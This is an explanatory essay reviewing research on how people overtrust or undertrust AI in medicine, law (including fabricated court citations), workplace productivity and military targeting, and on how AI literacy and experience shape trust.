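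A chatbot can help patients more when it asks them questions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit. Everyone used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for some participants it had only minimal instructions. For the rest, it followed a set procedure that began with questions about symptoms and medical history and ended with a list of topics to raise with the doctor.

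After the structured conversations, 74% of people felt prepared, compared with 57% after the others. Independent clinicians, who didn't know the study's design, judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of structured conversations and 51% of the others. They rated medical safety as high in both groups. Both groups used the same model, so the gain came from its instructions. This fits the evidence that users lose a lot by leaving out information.

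Unlike the people in most such studies, these participants had real medical concerns. A doctor still made the decisions and could correct a mistake before it did harm. But the researchers work for Google, and only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey. Every participant also used an AI, so the study can't show that a chatbot is better than none. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so how well prepared someone feels may be a poor guide to how well prepared they are.

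Medical training can also help people get more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students worked on prepared cases, so they didn't have to decide which of their own symptoms to mention. They also knew enough medicine to judge the model's answers.

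In further Gallup figures reported in FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, 22% of users believed that AI had helped them identify a problem sooner, and 14% said they had skipped a doctor's visit because of it. Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary, and some of the problems identified early were probably false alarms, but most users will never find out whether theirs was.

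### Legal advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

People also take legal questions to chatbots, and here too they often can't judge the answer. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) cites an earlier survey in which 45% of people said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice. To find out whether people would act on such advice, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and three UK lawyers answer the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

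In the first experiment, 50 people who didn't know who had written each answer gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. Another 50 who did know gave ChatGPT's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, not a significant difference. In a repeat with 78 people who didn't know the source, participants again rated ChatGPT's advice higher, by 7.08 to 6.82. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two apart and did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59.

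The preference for ChatGPT's advice over the lawyers' is real but small. It can't show that participants trusted ChatGPT too much, because the researchers never assessed whether the advice was correct. Participants also had no legal problem of their own and nothing at stake. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

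Another problem appears in two of the published examples, where the client's question contained a doubtful assumption and ChatGPT built its answer on it. One client was building a metal fence, and the council had refused permission and told them to use plain timber. ChatGPT advised the client to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence of the permitted height needs no planning permission, whatever its color or material, unless the property is protected in some way. Another client gave what seems to be the wrong name for a traffic law. ChatGPT repeated the name, while the lawyer worked out which act the client probably meant. Someone who doesn't know the law can't be expected to notice such a mistake, so the poor answer would look fine to them.

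Chatbots could still be valuable to people who can't afford a lawyer. Schneiders and colleagues cite a study of tax law in which OpenAI's models were highly accurate when given the correct legal texts, though less accurate than expert tax lawyers. As in medicine, this result doesn't show how well a tenant who only partly remembers their lease would do with the same model.

### Court filings with invented cases

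A language model writes a legal citation by producing text that is likely to come next. Citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume, law report, page and year, so a model that has learned the pattern can produce a real-looking citation for a case that doesn't exist. To prevent this, specialist legal tools search a database first and give the model what they find. Such tools still hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

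The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to the airline's motion to dismiss because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and quoted from them.

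When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written these too, and they contained more invented citations. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record.

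The lawyers relied on ChatGPT's wrong answers without a proper check, even though the stakes were real. Lack of feedback can excuse people who rely on a chatbot's drug advice, but not these lawyers, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a few minutes. Suppose a filing has ten citations and each is 95% likely to be real. The chance that at least one is fake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a fake always led to a $5,000 fine, skipping the check would cost $2,000 on average, far more than half an hour of most lawyers' time is worth.

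But lawyers have kept filing such citations. Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill. That is an increase of roughly 450 a quarter. Charlotin had said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that new decisions had leveled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. The later rate may be higher partly because older decisions can take time to reach the database.

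The count includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out fakes that nobody caught, and it can't give an error rate without the number of filings that people prepared with AI. It also can't separate lawyers who overtrusted ChatGPT from those who doubted it but relied on it anyway because they were short of time.

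The database records whether a lawyer or a person without one used the AI. Of five decisions it lists from April to June 2023, two involved lawyers and three involved people representing themselves, which is far too few to estimate the overall split. Lawyers have a professional duty to check the AI's output and usually have the means to do it. People who represent themselves may have neither a lawyer nor a legal database, so a chatbot may be the only help available. Courts can still penalize them for mistakes. In Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association, one of the five, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and imposed legal fees and costs after a filing cited two invented cases.

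Some lawyers repeat the mistake even after a court has caught them, which suggests that knowing about the problem isn't always enough to prevent it. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs contained numerous invented cases. According to Scientific American, he had promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

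## How AI is judged at work and in the armed forces

The lawyers who filed invented cases made their own choice to rely on a chatbot, but in a company or an army, managers and commanders often decide which AI tools other people will use, and for what. If they have no test results for those tasks, they have to go by what staff say about how much AI helps them and by their own impressions of any chatbot they use.

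Even AI developers ask their staff for impressions. According to METR (2026), Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people about productivity for its published assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack for Claude Mythos.

### What staff think they gain

An AI tool that improves people's work on one task can worsen it on another that looks similar. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues showed this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. Another task required them to combine a company's figures with notes from interviews. About 84% of consultants without AI got this task right, and the share was 19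 percentage points lower among those using GPT-4.

The researchers chose the last task because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the 19 points aren't a general failure rate. Current models are also far better. But the experiment is still a good early example of AI performing unevenly at work. A manager who had tried GPT-4 only on the shoe tasks would have had excellent reasons to buy it, and no sign that it would do badly on tasks like the last one.

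Experienced workers can also be wrong about whether a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

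| | Effect of AI on completion time | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

The measured effect comes from the times the developers themselves reported for each task, so their overall impression was at odds with their own records. They had done some tasks with AI and some without, but never the same task both ways, and a developer who finished a task in 71 minutes with AI could not know that it would have taken an hour without it.

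The trial had only 16 participants, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would mean that AI hadn't saved them time, though they believed it had saved them 20%. The trial measured beliefs about speed, which are one reason people rely on a tool, but not beliefs about whether its code was correct.

The slowdown has probably since become a speedup. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both results are consistent with no effect, as the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

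METR thinks the true gain is larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's work and makes no difference to the rest. It saves 17% overall, but if the developer keeps every task in that third out of the experiment, the experiment will find no saving.

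METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. In a progress report for the same month, METR still concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but says this type of trial will be unreliable from now on.

The tools have improved, but it is unclear whether developers now judge them more accurately. To find out, METR would need to compare developers' impressions with a reliable measurement of their speed, which is hard to get because the developers who expect the most from AI are the least willing to be measured.

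For now, companies' evidence of how AI affects work comes mostly from surveys. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Both can be true, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard where a simple chart would have been enough. A manager who assumes that working three times as fast produces three times the value is therefore expecting more than the staff themselves report.

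Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may also do different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean toward people with strong views.

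### Small savings that feel large

People also overestimate AI's benefits on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you note. One group predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, on a seven-point scale. Another group did the tasks and were randomly assigned to work alone or to use GPT-4o.

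| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People judged their own speed well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds wasn't statistically significant, and on the easier half of the tasks people were 10 seconds slower with AI. Most of the delay came from writing the prompt, which took 48.7 seconds on average, even though people had pasted 41% of the prompts from the instructions.

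Yu and colleagues describe such use as inefficient, which is too harsh given their own figures on effort. People randomly assigned to use AI found the jobs easier, and someone may reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes slightly longer. In the other two experiments, people who used AI reported slightly *more* effort, but they had chosen to use it, and those who found a job hard may have been more likely to ask for help, so the experiment with random assignment is better evidence.

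In another experiment, using AI made people more likely to choose it again. People who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. This is direct evidence that a little use can strengthen a mistaken belief, but the experiment covered only the next few minutes, and some people may have just kept working the way they started.

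Participants in these experiments could lose no more than a few seconds. But overestimating the time a tool saves can distort a more serious decision, because the reliance threshold, L / (G + L), depends on the gain G. If a wrong answer takes 67.5 seconds to correct and a right one saves 7.5, the threshold is 90%. Someone who believes that a right answer saves 55.7 seconds will set the threshold at 55%, and will rely on a tool that is right 70% of the time.

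### From a leader's own use to everyone's

Maj. Gen. Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told an Army convention that "Chat and I are really close lately." According to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), he had used a chatbot to predict logistical shortfalls and to help with personal decisions, and encouraged his subordinates to do the same. His remarks illustrate how a commander's habits might spread through a unit, but they don't show that he trusted the chatbot too much or made a bad decision because of it.

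Crispin Burke, the retired Army pilot who wrote the article, worries that senior leaders are especially easy to mislead. He cites early research suggesting that executives use AI far more than junior staff do, and says they may trust it more because their staff deal with more of the errors. If so, a leader who sees only the finished memo gives the chatbot credit for corrections that staff made. Burke's article is commentary, and no study covered here has tested whether leaders who use chatbots more go on to deploy them more widely.

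GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to Nichols, who also describes a Pentagon poster that reads "I want YOU to use AI." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's examples of what AI could do ranged from drafting correspondence to analyzing drone footage. The number of users doesn't measure how many of them trust AI too much. But drafting letters teaches a person very little about how well a model analyzes footage, and the military encourages both uses.

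Senior officers at least say that their trust in AI depends on how it is used. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges considered descriptions of AI systems with varying features. They put more trust in AI that was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left humans some control, and in AI under international oversight. These preferences are sensible, but the officers were given each system's features. A commander who starts using a new model has to find out how precise it is, and might judge that by how well it has handled memos.

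Developers can lack this information too. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported that an Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company hadn't validated its model for compiling targeting lists, meaning it hadn't measured how often the model is right on that task. Anthropic also couldn't see how the military was using its tools, and its officials learned only afterwards that the tools had been used to help plan the January raid into Venezuela. A former senior military official called the process almost a "journey of discovery for the government."

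The official reportedly expressed a worry, which is not evidence that any target was wrong. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the administration, which had barred federal agencies from using the company's products. But nobody can know whether a model passes the reliance threshold for a task without measuring its accuracy on that task, and the threshold for choosing whom to attack is about as high as any.

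### How people respond to AI in targeting experiments

In the largest experiment on this question, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

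The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to follow it most, because people who know nothing about a technology may fear it and those who know a lot have learned its limits. They combined three measures into an index of AI background and estimated how often people would change their answer after receiving the AI's input.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
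| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, recognizing AI in apps) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits their theory, but the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Following good advice isn't a bias, so the curve isn't quite a measure of automation bias. Its right-hand end is based on few people, since only a quarter of respondents scored above about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. The survey dates from 2022, and "experience" didn't mean using a chatbot, so the curve can't show how months of using ChatGPT affect a person's judgment.

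Another of their results applies more directly to unvalidated tools. People changed their answers most often for a human when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still undergoing testing. Apparently, when people lack evidence about a particular system, they rely on a fairly good opinion of AI in general.

Wrong answers from an AI misled future officers less often than they misled the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully could be enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only trials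 in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The researchers think West Point's training may explain this, but the two groups also differed in many other ways and were surveyed three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

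Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion to AI was much more common than automation bias. That figure looks too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one would then count as having rejected its advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

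People deferred far more in an experiment where they couldn't check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played the operator of an armed drone, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

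When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. These figures imply that people gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but far too little to offset the harm from the robot's random advice.

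These participants had little reason to think the robot was more accurate than they were, since they knew nothing about its record and never learned whether an answer was correct. Those who rated it as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. Those who gave in had also been less sure of themselves beforehand, so they deferred partly because they doubted their memories, which were better than they realized.

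Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task wasn't meant to copy real drone operations. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine, and they might have deferred to a confident colleague just as often.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information about the target removed the difference. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the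 team found no evidence of automation bias.

These results are consistent with Holbrook's, because people can defer to a machine when they doubt their own memory and still prefer a human source when they have one. Approving fewer strikes on an AI's word doesn't necessarily mean judging better, because that depends on whether the AI or the officers were right more often. Soldiers may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching than they would be in a war, and Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

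People seem even more wary of AI when the questions are moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethics decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot's advice blindly, although people who do so may not notice or admit it.

### Real errors, and the cost of hesitation

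Militaries have made fatal errors with automated systems, but the known cases are much older than chatbots. In 2003, errors in how the Patriot air defense system tracked and identified aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as chains of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, discuss air defense incidents alongside accidents with Tesla's Autopilot and with Boeing and Airbus planes.

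No published investigation appears to have traced an operational error to someone's familiarity with chatbots. The experiments make such an error plausible, since people misjudge what AI does for them and sometimes follow bad advice about whom to shoot. But no experiment measured participants' past chatbot use and then observed them in a real operation.

Accounts of AI in actual wars are also disputed. Early reports on Lavender, a system that Israel used to suggest targets in Gaza, described operators approving its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and say that the system's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If they are right, the people who set the rules may have knowingly accepted a high risk of error, and more skeptical operators might have changed little.

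Refusing to trust a system can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Disregarding the system wasn't a safe default, because the crew then relied on their own judgment, which was worse than the system's.

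Hesitating to use AI also means that work takes more time and staff. If AI really does cut the returning developers' working time by 18%, a developer who refuses to use it needs 22% longer for the same work (1 / 0.82). The possible reductions are much larger in the military. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. A commander who rejected such a system because of one odd mistake could leave troops unprotected or have to choose targets using poorer information.

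The same speed makes careful checking harder. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. That is over 180 times as many, so if the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less than 1% of the attention it would have had before. Shereshevsky's own concern is that armies may then attack far more lawful targets they would once have left alone. This argument is theoretical, and it would hold even if every target were correct and nobody overtrusted the system.

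Someone still has to decide how many reviewers there are and how much time they get. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, even operators who would have judged it well on their own will make errors. The West Point cadets could keep their own answer in every round, but an officer with 50 targets to approve by evening may not have that freedom.

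## Who overtrusts, who undertrusts, and how experience changes it

Whether casual use leads people to trust AI too much or too little depends on the task, on which errors they notice, and on how they rate their own ability. Many studies find that people expect more of AI than it can do, but there are clear exceptions. The adults whom Dreyfuss and Raux asked about school mathematics were almost exactly right, on average, about ChatGPT's overall success rate. Participants in a study by Anthis and colleagues bid as if a drawing tool would succeed less often than they had just seen it succeed.

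### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before ChatGPT existed, psychologists had found both reluctance to rely on algorithms and a preference for their advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the person. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that participants moved their estimates further toward the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

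The two results are compatible because Logg's participants got advice without seeing the algorithm fail. A chatbot user who has never noticed a mistake is in a similar position. A user who has just caught an obvious mistake is closer to Dietvorst's participants, and may turn away from a system that is still better than the alternative, as parents did after Dewey's odd answers.

How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Logg and colleagues found that people relied on it less when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with an AI's help, likewise concludes that overestimating one's own competence can keep people from relying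 on AI when it would help. For example, a person who is right 50% of the time but believes they are right 75% of the time will reject an AI's answers even if they know the AI is right 70% of the time.

People's preference for AI also depends on the task. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 1,099 people whether they would rather have a human or an AI do each of 26 tasks, such as predicting how funny a joke is. The more objective a task seemed, the more people leaned toward AI. In slides on the same research, Tully and colleagues use "algorithm aversion" for any relative preference for a human decision-maker. That is broader than Dietvorst's finding, and such a preference is undertrust only if the algorithm would do the job better.

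### Overestimating one's own work with AI

People tend to overrate the work they do with a chatbot. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside them on the screen. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, and afterwards they estimated three scores.

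| Score out of 20 | Average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT's, on its own | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Their own, without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (an earlier sample of 3,543 people) |

The second row is the most direct evidence of overtrust, because people thought ChatGPT was right 89% of the time when it was right only 68%. Some people must have given impossible estimates above 20, since answers between 0 and 20 can't vary as much as these did. But those answers don't explain the overestimate. The researchers also split participants into four groups by score, and the two groups whose answers varied much less gave average estimates of 17.7 and 18.0 out of 20, close to the overall 89%.

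Using ChatGPT was still the right choice, since these people scored well above the earlier sample. They overestimated both ChatGPT and themselves, but correctly judged that ChatGPT was better. On a task where people should rely on ChatGPT only if it is right at least 80% of the time, the same overestimate would lead them to accept answers that weren't good enough.

The researchers found that 59% of participants described using ChatGPT in ways that showed high trust, such as pasting in a question and taking the answer. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release about the study, reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per question. The paper counts 11,944 messages, an average of 2.4 per question, so a minority must have sent many more.

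A second study suggests that much of the overestimation would have happened without AI. It included 207 people who worked alone, and everyone was promised a bonus for accurately estimating their score. ChatGPT raised scores but left the size of the error about the same. People with it overestimated their score by 3.8 points (an estimate of 17.1 against an actual 13.3), and people without it by 3.9 (13.6 against 9.7).

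This comparison may be too favorable to AI, though, because people who score higher have less room to overestimate their scores. Someone who scores 13.3 out of 20 can overestimate by at most 6.7 points, while someone who scores 9.7 can overestimate by up to 10.3. People with ChatGPT overestimated by 57% of the maximum possible, and people without it by 38%. Using a statistical model that accounts for this limit, Fernandes and colleagues also found more bias among the ChatGPT users in the first study than in the earlier sample.

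People don't always overestimate their performance either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants on average scored higher on a final test than they had predicted. Those who had worked alone underestimated their score by 0.9 points out of six, and those who had used an AI assistant without any extra features underestimated theirs by 0.5. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Law school logic problems may be a task on which people tend to overestimate how well they did.

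### Does knowing more about AI help?

The evidence is weak for the most widely repeated finding from Fernandes and colleagues, that people who know more about AI judge their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the HIIT release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But only one of the three parts of their AI questionnaire, the one on technical understanding, was significantly related to overestimation. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. Participants also rated their own knowledge. People who tend to rate themselves highly would do so both on the questionnaire and when estimating their test score, which could produce the correlation even if real knowledge had no effect.

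Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI with questions that had right and wrong answers, and found that those who knew less were more willing to use it. In four surveys, about 64 to 74% of respondents predicted the opposite. The researchers also asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all of them chose customers who knew more about AI.

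Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. In one study, 1,000 people took a 17-question test and then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table converts the results into the average difference between two people whose test scores are ten points apart.

| Opinion of AI | Person who scored ten points higher |
|---|---|
| Willingness to adopt AI products | 0.4 lower |
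| Sense that AI is magical | 1.3 lower |
| Feelings of awe | 1.4 lower |
| Belief that AI is capable | 0.7 higher |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | 0.9 lower |

The people who knew least about AI were the keenest to use it, but they also thought it less capable and feared it more, so it is hard to say they overtrusted it. The questions about capability covered tasks that AI can do, such as composing a song and recommending music, so the people who knew more were probably closer to the truth on those tasks.

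The link also depends on the task. In another study, with 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to give it tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humor or emotions, while those who knew more were more willing to give it tasks that don't. All these studies compared people who already differed in knowledge, so they can't show that a course on AI would make anyone less keen to use it.

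There is less evidence on chatbots specifically. One of the seven studies asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tools, including image generators, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the link between knowing less about AI and using it more was much stronger for the other tools than for text AI. People who knew less had tried a wider range of AI products, which is weak evidence of how much they use a chatbot. In a separate study of 234 students, though, those who knew less were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments.

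Fernandes and colleagues and Tully and colleagues can both be right because they measured different things. Fernandes and colleagues related people's opinion of their own AI knowledge to how far they overestimated a score, while Tully and colleagues related tested knowledge to willingness to use AI. A student who knows little about AI may happily let it write an essay while doubting that the essay is any good, and a programmer who knows a lot may use it more selectively but still overestimate the result. Neither study related tested knowledge to the gap between a person's trust in AI and its accuracy, so neither shows whether AI literacy protects people from overtrust.

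### What a few weeks of use change

*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway as they got used to My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The participants had little experience with it beforehand. They used it however they liked for four weeks in 2024 and answered open questions about it three times.

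The users' trust changed in different directions. Some found the chatbot more natural to use and discovered new purposes for it, while others became more critical as they noticed errors, advertising or a lack of openness about their data. Many followed its suggestions on minor matters but doubted its facts. One man made a "banger carbonara" from its recipe. Another used it only for inspiration and ideas because he couldn't verify what it told him.

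Unlike the woman with the warfarin question, these users seem to have kept their trust in recipes separate from their trust in facts. But the researchers recruited them through their own personal and professional networks and repeatedly asked them to reflect on trust, which might make anyone more careful. The study also recorded what people wrote about their trust, but didn't check whether the chatbot's answers were right or whether people acted on them when it mattered.

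A single conversation can also make people more realistic about a chatbot's abilities, even if they enjoy using it. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), some of the 220 participants talked briefly with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. This was in April 2023, when many people had never used one. The participants who talked with the chatbot feared it less and enjoyed it more, but were more critical of its abilities.

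Talking to the chatbot also made people less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine. It didn't reduce their fear in more abstract areas or change their hopes for what AI could do for society. The result for medicine bears on overtrust because a short chat reveals almost nothing about medical AI. But people can become less afraid of AI without trusting it more, and those who were needlessly afraid may now judge it more accurately. The experiment would be hard to repeat because so many people have now used a chatbot.

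No large study appears to have followed the same people for months while measuring both their trust in a chatbot and its accuracy on their questions. Without one, researchers can't say whether trust usually settles near the level the chatbot's accuracy justifies.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys show that Americans are using AI more but are pessimistic about it. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults told the Pew Research Center they had used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the question's wording in between, so the true increase may differ somewhat. The full report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), covers 5,119 adults surveyed in February. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most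 remain skeptical* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that only 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected it to be bad.

Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, and they are also the most likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves. Using AI more therefore doesn't simply lead people to approve of it.

But these answers don't measure whether people trust what AI tells them. A person can expect AI to be bad for society because it works well enough to take people's jobs, and can still believe its tax advice. More specific questions get more favorable answers. For example, 30% of adults said that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Even a direct question about trust is a poor guide to behavior, since many people in the Gallup poll who had used AI for health information didn't trust it.

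### Undertrust from old experience

About half of US adults never use a chatbot. When Gottfried and colleagues asked them why, most said that a lack of interest, worries about privacy or possible errors, or not knowing how was at least a minor reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months. Many may have no need for one. But those who stay away because of errors don't see for themselves whether errors have become rarer, so an opinion they formed from a weak model, or from a news story about one, can last for years.

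People who keep using AI can also be slow to notice that it has improved. Suppose someone has checked 100 answers from an old model and found 80 of them right. A new model is right 98% of the time, but the person treats its answers as more evidence about the same chatbot. After n new answers, the overall success rate they have seen is

(80 + 0.98n) / (100 + n).

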